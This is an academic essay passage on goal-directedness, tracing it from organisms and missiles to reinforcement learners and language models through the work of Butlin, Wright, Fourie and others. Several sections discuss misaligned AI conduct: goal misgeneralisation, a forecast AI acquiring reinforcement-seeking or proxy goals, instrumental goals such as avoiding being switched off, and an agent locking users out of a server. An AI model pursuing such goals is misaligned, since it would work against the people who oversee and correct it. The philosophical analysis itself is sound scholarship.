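Two recent accounts of goal-directed behaviour in living things treat the possibility of error as one of the main facts that a theory should explain. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that an action is started and stopped by *markers* of goals and features of the environment, rather than by the goals and features themselves. For example, blood should clot when there is an injury, but a short sequence of amino acids that reliably marks injury, rather than the injury itself, directly activates the platelets that clotting requires. A marker can be present without the thing it marks, and Hill and colleagues argue that an organism must use markers to be prone to mistakes. They also think that mimicry depends on markers.

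The submission page was a marker for the historian. A working page usually means that a journal has editors, but this one was still online after its editors had gone. The automatic message of thanks was another marker, and it led her to stop once she had uploaded the paper. Heat is a similar marker for the missile. Markers can guide behaviour even when the journal has closed or the aircraft is too fast to catch, so they explain how an action can begin and proceed normally when it has no chance of success.

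They also suggest how to choose the type of behaviour, since we could group all the actions that the same marker sets off. But we still need to know what the marker indicates. For platelets, this is fairly clear, because Hill and colleagues focus on survival goals. Clotting has to happen when the body needs it, and only then, and the amino-acid sequence is useful because it marks those times. Heat has no comparable connection with a missile's survival, so if chasing an uncatchable aircraft is a mistake, it must be judged by something other than survival.

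Some animals measure their own behaviour against a standard. Hill and colleagues mention birds that learn to sing and have to practise and evaluate their songs before they need them. A young bird can therefore get a note wrong before another bird has heard it. The missile does not evaluate its steering. The historian could have evaluated her choice of journal, though she may not have.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also look for the standard in the organism, but they base it on how the organism maintains itself. A heart's function is to pump blood because the other organs depend on its pumping and it depends on them. They think something similar is true of behaviour, where a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a large web of interdependent habits can set standards for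 each of its members.

Barandiaran and Rama give three minimal requirements for teleological behaviour. The action must start in a way that connects it to a goal. While it is under way, the agent must compensate for disturbances or try other strategies. Finally, the action must end in a way that makes sense given the goal. The agent may recognise success and move on, give up for an appropriate reason, or persist, if its persistence is sensitive to the goal.

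The historian meets all three. She went to the submission page because she wanted to publish her paper, and she converted the file when it was in the wrong format. After six months of silence, she will probably write to the editor, and when she learns that the journal has closed, she will try another. Her upload is goal-directed because of its place among her other activities and aims, whether or not it had any tendency to get the paper published.

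They treat error as a lack of coordination within or between the branches of such a network. Their main example is the "A-not-B error", which Jean Piaget described in infants. An infant finds a toy in place A several times, then watches someone hide it in place B, but still reaches for A. On their view, the infant really is trying to get the toy, but the habit of reaching for A does not fit the goal it is supposed to serve.

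The historian's mistake is harder to describe in this way, because there was no conflict when she uploaded the paper. If she had died the next day, her submission would never have conflicted with anything else she did. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that an action can depend on something being true, and that hers depended on someone being there to read the paper. But that would place the mistake partly in the world outside her.

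They would presumably not say that the missile has standards of its own, since they contrast living things with cars and tables, which do not maintain themselves. But their third requirement suggests a test for machines that does not require them to be alive. The missile corrects its course, but it stops chasing only when it runs out of fuel, regardless of how the chase is going.

Suppose engineers add a sensor that estimates the distance to the heat source. If the distance has grown for five seconds, the missile abandons the chase and looks for another source. It still has no beliefs, but its behaviour now depends on whether the chase is working. It would leave the aircraft that was flying at 900 metres per second after five seconds, when the gap had grown from 2 to 3 kilometres. Nissen used the example of a person who would give up at the sight of a formidable lock to show that one can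 have a goal without being persistent. Giving up, as this missile does, is better evidence that it was trying to reach the aircraft than following the aircraft until the fuel ran out, as the old missile did.

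## Machines that learn: goals from training, 2020 to 2026

The engineers who let a missile abandon hopeless chases decided that it should give up once its distance from the target had grown for five seconds. For many newer machines, engineers choose how to score the machine's outputs and how the scores change the machine, but they don't write the resulting behaviour. If such a machine does something in order to bring about a result, that need not be because anyone built in the behaviour for that purpose.

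Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that gives loan applicants a credit score. It is a neural network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are called weights. SmartCredit has about 150,000 connections. Its programmers have millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. They feed in a case and compare the network's score with the assessor's, and the program adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, its scores are close to the assessors'. With other data, the same network could have learned to guess people's favourite films.

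It is no accident that SmartCredit's weights produce sensible scores, even though nobody chose each weight individually. The program kept adjustments because they reduced the error, which looks like a consequence-etiology. The history reading of Wright's because condition allows for learning as well as design, so on that reading SmartCredit seems to have a goal.

### Dretske's bird and an image classifier

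Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks which learning machines are agents, in the minimal sense of things that act in pursuit of goals. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which an output of type B is an action only if three conditions hold:

(i) the system has internal states of some type R that are correlated with a feature E of its surroundings,

(ii) it learns to produce B when it is in an R-state, and

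(iii) it learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in front of it. The bird pecks, likes the taste, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. If grey stones had triggered the state instead, pecking would not have brought food and the connection would not have formed. Dretske was willing to say that the bird pecks because it "thinks" there is a red pellet there.

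Without the requirement of learning, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett asked why evolution or design could not establish the connection just as well. Butlin agrees that the requirement needs more defence, but suggests that an agent must be somewhat independent of what its designers knew. The homing torpedo is not an agent on this view, because its engineers did all the learning.

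Butlin objects that Dretske's three conditions are all met by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, AlexNet gave every category a probability, and the training algorithm then used the correct label to adjust the network's weights. Some pattern of activity inside the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation it learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurred. Yet AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything. It has the function of classifying pictures, but that does not make it an agent, since hearts also have a function and are not agents.

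### How credit passes back to an earlier action

AlexNet's training was *supervised*, so the feedback specified the correct output for each picture, and its answers made no difference to which picture came next. In *reinforcement learning*, the feedback is only a number, the reward, and the program's next situation depends partly on what it just did. The program is trained to maximise its total reward over a whole episode, such as one game. Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the screen's pixels and the score. In such games, a move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach the part with the most points.

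DQN used a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program raises Q(s, a) if the error is positive, meaning that things have turned out better than it estimated, and lowers it if the error is negative.

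Butlin explains this with a small diagram of states and actions, to which we add a story and numbers. A program starts each game in a hall. It can pick up a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing. The door leads to a room where it can take a treasure worth 10 points, which also ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, and let the program correct each estimate by half the error. It has picked up the coin often enough to estimate its value at 2, and all its other estimates are 0. Programs of this kind make some choices at random, and in one game it opens the door.

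The error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so that estimate stays the same. The program then takes the treasure. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5. The next time the program opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25.

| Time through the door | Error for opening the door | New estimate for the door | Error for taking the treasure | New estimate for the treasure |
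|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Fourth | 3.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 9.4 |

After the second time, the estimate for the door is higher than the estimate for the coin, so the program now chooses to open the door. Eventually the estimates settle at 9 for the door and 10 for the treasure. Opening the door never earned a point itself, so its estimate rose only because it led to a place where the program could earn points.

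Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when a system produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over an episode. In his view, something is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. He counts a process as sensitive to instrumental value if it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and has the function of promoting a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes.

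Q-learning is only one way to meet this requirement. The R-Max method builds one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each state, then calculates several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action. A program that learns which of several fruit machines pays best is not an agent under this requirement, because pulling one lever does not change what the next pull can earn. A program that plans a route from a map its programmer supplied isn't an agent either, because it has learned nothing.

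### What Butlin asks for beyond Wright's conditions

Recent writers on AI often take consequence-etiology from Dretske, Ruth Millikan or Nicholas Shea, but Butlin also cites Wright's 1973 paper on functions and Boorse's example of the leaking hose. Like Shea, he holds that natural selection and learning from feedback both give rise to functions, whereas a history like the leak's does not. In his view, AlexNet's weights can have functions because training stabilised them for their effects, but only a whole system that interacts with its surroundings over episodes can have a goal.

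The program in the hall meets both of Wright's conditions. Opening the door tends to lead to the treasure, and the program opens the door because of that tendency. Wright's formula did not specify how a tendency could influence the behaviour of something that knows nothing about it. The temporal-difference errors show step by step how this happens in the program, even though no engineer knows that the door leads to treasure.

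But AlexNet seems to meet Wright's conditions too. Answering "panda" when the panda pattern occurs tends to produce the correct label, and that is why AlexNet gives that answer. Butlin's extra requirement excludes AlexNet, but it also excludes the torpedo, which Wright wanted to include. The disagreement may be partly about words, because Butlin does not claim to define goal-directed behaviour in animals, which psychologists contrast with habit. He wants to separate the standards that apply to agents from those that apply to things like hearts.

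One of Butlin's cases is harder to settle this way. Suppose engineers record what the trained program does in each state, then train a second network to copy it by supervised learning. The copy also opens the door, but its training contained no treasure, only the correct output for the hall, "open the door". Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because instrumental value explains only where its training data came from. Wright's analysis seems to imply the opposite, because if trials by a torpedo's engineers can explain why it turns, the first program's trials can explain why the copy opens the door.

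Butlin favours history over present sensitivity. In his view, a program that engineers have frozen after training is still an agent, though it can no longer learn, while a perfect replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not be one at first. Suppose someone replaces the treasure with an empty box. A program that can still learn will open the door five more times before its estimate falls below the coin's 2 points, much like the rat with the disconnected lever. A frozen program will go on opening the door for ever, and on Butlin's view it will still be acting.

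### Points, treasure or a red tile

On Butlin's account, the program's goal is greater reward, but we might equally say that its goal is the treasure. If the treasure always stood on a red tile during training, then reaching the tile, taking the treasure and earning points always happened together.

Engineers could test whether the treasure or the red tile guides the program by moving the treasure to a blue tile. If the program walks round the furniture to the red tile and stops there, the tile was guiding it, as the light guided Wright's plankton. AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Fourie (2025) explains in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that such a system competently pursues something other than the training reward, rather than acting at random or failing entirely.

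The program's history supports a different answer. Its estimates changed in response to points, and would not have risen if the tile had been there without points. So the program learned to walk to the tile because that led to points, although it now follows the tile. If we treat the program as Wright treated the plankton, the red tile is the goal and earning points is the function. This is not how Butlin used the word "goal".

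The same choice arises in forecasts about much more capable systems. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers rival hypotheses about the goals that training would give Agent-3, an imagined future AI. One is that Agent-3 would end up with the goal of getting reinforced, because pursuing that goal earns the most reinforcement. The forecast objects that this does not really happen with people, except perhaps drug addicts, and that it is unclear what such a system would do where it obviously could not get any reinforcement. Another is that Agent-3 would acquire proxies, aims that happened to go with high reward during training, like the red tile.

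### Language models

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Butlin argued in 2022 that this training does not make it an agent. The correct next word is already in the text, and the model's prediction does not affect the next input. A model completes "once upon a" with "time" because that is the likely next word, not because "time" will make the rest of the story easier to predict.

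When people use the model to write a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Choosing a word for the sake of later ones could then be useful, but Butlin thinks the model can't learn to do this from prediction alone. The post *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a model that learns by prediction has no apparent incentive to develop ways of affecting the world that extend over more than one prediction.

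Developers usually add further training, some of it reinforcement learning. Butlin's example was InstructGPT, which learned from human judgements of its responses. Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université summarise how he has since classified chatbots. A chatbot without further training is a borderline case, depending on whether it learns systematically enough within a conversation. He gives a qualified yes to one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its individual words can be instrumental, since the training can favour early words for what they lead to, but each training episode covers a single prompt rather than a conversation. Such training could teach a chatbot to write "there are two reasons" in order to set out a list, but not to ask a question now in order to give better advice three replies later. Butlin does count language-model agents that have memories and explicit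 lists of goals.

Two models with the same architecture can therefore differ in whether they have goals. If developers reward a model for completing a long programming task, it has to open files, run tests and respond to the results. Its outputs then affect its later inputs during training, much as opening the door did.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, is more doubtful about extending these ideas to language models. The doubts concern *teleosemantics*, the theory that an inner state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. Cojocariu thinks the theory became credible through its application to animals without language, which evolved to feed and flee, and that it loses its force when the selection is for adequate language. On this view, the model's connection with the world then derives from that of its human raters.

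This objection is about meaning, but it also applies to goals. A frog that snaps at something that isn't a fly goes hungry, whatever anyone believes. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening time for a café and the rater believes it, training favours the wrong answer. The chatbot's replies would then occur because they tend to satisfy raters, not because they tend to inform people. The objection is weaker when a computer does the checking, since a program that a model writes either passes its tests or doesn't. Even so, a program that passes its tests may not do what the user wanted.

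*Goals Without Authors*, by the nonprofit AI safety organisation LawZero, uses the phrase "implicit agency" for goals that nobody wrote into a trained model. LawZero thinks the best evidence for implicit agency comes from experiments, but notes that these have tended to find signs of it without showing whether architecture, training or data produced it. This is a large gap on Wright's analysis, since his "because" condition is about the source of the behaviour.

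### Cheese, stones and black holes

Researchers who want to know a system's goals usually test its behaviour or look inside it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that there is no established way to determine goals reliably, and combine the two approaches. They have a language model cross a grid, compare its moves with the best possible ones, and analyse its internal representations.

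Behavioural measures often build on Dennett's view of goals. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and three colleagues propose that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by supposing it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that always takes the single best route through a maze to some cheese gets the highest score, and a mouse that moves at random gets the lowest.

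Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a measure can confuse having a goal with being able to affect whether it comes about. If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. MacDermott's measure gives both mice zero, and no other behaviour could have scored higher. The mouse is much like the historian with the closed journal. A stone that cannot move also does as well as it can at getting cheese. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour again looks optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that researchers could deal with some of these cases by first measuring what a system can do, then asking how fully it uses that ability for a given task.

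They think it is harder to decide how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Adding a condition to the description gives a new goal, and the behaviour so far may fit both. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is similarly difficult. *introducing project telos*, an online post about a research project on AI goals, points out that the same behaviour can be rational given many reward functions. The project therefore looks for goals, which are broader than reward functions.

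The calculation is much harder when a second mouse is racing for the cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Identifying goals from a system's internals is also difficult. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), trained a classifier to detect goal-directedness from the activity inside a model. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that two systems can have the same goal and quite different internals. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be aware only of looking for something yellow when it is in fact searching for cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that a classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than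 chance.

The experiment is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the classifier may be at fault, and they gave it raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activity. By Butlin's standard, the small networks had no goals anyway, because they only sorted data.

Their conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively also seems too strong. Someone who goes out to buy cheese may not have decided which kind, but it is still a fact that she went for cheese and not for a hammer. Most of their arguments concern how we could tell what a system's goal is, and Okasha separated that question from what gives the system its goal. Engineers who train a machine also know much more about it than the alien scientists knew about the missile, since they can keep the scoring rule and a record of the training.

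Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that researchers should stop trying to define and detect goals and instead watch how agents behave together in realistic simulations. This would be a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour. But if an agent locked its users out of a simulated server, we would want to know why before predicting what it would do on a real server. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the value of a simulation depends on how closely it resembles later use.

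### Changing what the machine stores

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is more optimistic. It proposes tests in which researchers intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one.

We can see how such a test might work by comparing two programs that have both learned to open the door. One uses R-Max, so it has a table of rewards. If we change the treasure's entry from 10 to 0, it will pick up the coin in the next game. The other uses Q-learning. If we change its estimate for taking the treasure from 10 to 0, it will still open the door in the next game, because its estimate for the door is still 9. The first program stores its goal separately from its way of pursuing it and the second does not, a difference we could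 not have found just by watching them play.

Such tests avoid some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections. An experimenter can put cheese into an empty maze, and two machines can both pass even if their insides are quite different. But the tests would not show whether the entry in the table stood for the treasure or for the red tile. Like the aliens' experiments, they would also leave Wright's "because" condition partly untested. It is unclear, too, what counts as stored information. A thermostat's dial setting presumably does. Bending a bowl changes where a marble in it comes to rest, but we would not want to say that the bowl stores the marble's goal.

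### Means that nobody asked for

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, pay particular attention to *instrumental goals*. These are aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, that would help with many different final goals. Fourie uses Aristotle to ask what sort of thing instrumental goals are.

On this view, AI systems are complicated artefacts whose ends people impose. A bed is for sleeping on because of its makers and users, not because of anything in the nature of wood. Once the end is fixed, other things become necessary for it. A bed has to be stable and roughly level, and a house needs bricks and beams. Aristotle called this *hypothetical necessity*. If people give a machine a long task where resources are scarce, getting more of them may become necessary in the same way, even if nobody mentioned it.

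The second source Fourie describes is accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a user's request may combine with a system's abilities in a way nobody foresaw. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals as features of such systems rather than expect to remove them like bugs.

Hypothetical necessity does not by itself explain why a machine does anything. Building a house requires bricks, but that requirement does not make bricks arrive. Some process has to turn the usefulness of a means into behaviour, and Q-learning is one example. The program received no reward for opening the door, but its learning rule led it to open the door because doing so was necessary for reaching the treasure. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, as "required" was in Charles Taylor's definition, because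 the program would still learn to open a door if either of two doors led to the treasure.

Behaviour that arises by accident fits Wright's analysis less well, because what it tends to bring about is not the reason it occurs. A man who unexpectedly meets his debtor at the market did not go there to get his money back. He might go for that reason next week, and a machine that is still learning could likewise come to repeat a lucky accident because of its results.

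One of Fourie's practical suggestions is to shorten the period over which a system plans. In the treasure game, the estimate for the door settles at 10 × γ. If γ is 0.1, the estimate is only 1 point, so the program keeps picking up the coin, which is worth 2. This stops it from learning to use the door as a means to something else, but also from getting the treasure.

### Which teleology suits an AI

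Cappelen and Dever ask what the outputs of AI systems mean, and one theory they consider makes the answer depend on what a system is for. They list three possible sources of this purpose: the designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's equivalent of survival, and the goals of people and AI taken together as one system. They do not choose between these, but suggest preferring the one that would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. Wright would probably find this test odd, because the reason a machine does something does not depend on what would be useful for us to believe.

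The chain of purposes also has no obvious stopping point. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, notes that a training procedure optimised the language model, a person optimised the procedure, and evolution optimised the person. In *dialogue on what it means for something to have a function*, one participant dislikes basing everything on biological evolution, because nobody has proved that all agency must come from it.

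Cappelen and Dever's story about a bank shows a difference that matters more for goals. A programmer trains a program to spot loans that customers will not repay, then changes the scoring so that the program avoids the costliest mistakes. Finally the programmer scores it on the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, and the head of the bank asks what the program looks for in an application.

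"Loans that will improve the bank's financial health" does not adequately explain what the program detects. If a human adviser said this, we would think he was keeping his method to himself. He must be looking for some property P, and he looks for it *because* loans with P are good for the bank. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should not confuse what the program detects with why it detects it. P is like the red tile, except that nobody has yet identified P. Cappelen and Dever then imagine a program that can also change its own scoring rule. Its programmers might not even know what score it was working towards.

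*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people preferred explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour that mentioned its goals. It adds that a rejected loan applicant may reasonably expect an explanation in terms of the bank's financial aims, even when the program has no clear goal of its own. Those aims belong to the bank, as Popa would say, and do not explain P.

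*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes basing a system's functions on its present use instead of its training history. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it for something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if it learned only to predict text. A part of the chatbot has a function if it helps the chatbot answer those questions, whether or not any engineer knows about the part. The paper compares this to Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function.

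This suits researchers who study the insides of AI systems, since they mostly want to explain how a system does its present job or why it fails. But the Roman concrete is not a clear case against the view that functions depend on history. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because the concrete lasted, the minerals were there because of what they did, which is what Wright's formula for functions requires.

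A machine can be put to a new use without behaving any differently, as the captured missile was. If a company offers a chatbot that used to answer factual questions as a toy for children, its deployment function is now to entertain. But it would still give the same reply to the same question, so we have no reason to think its replies are now directed at a different goal.
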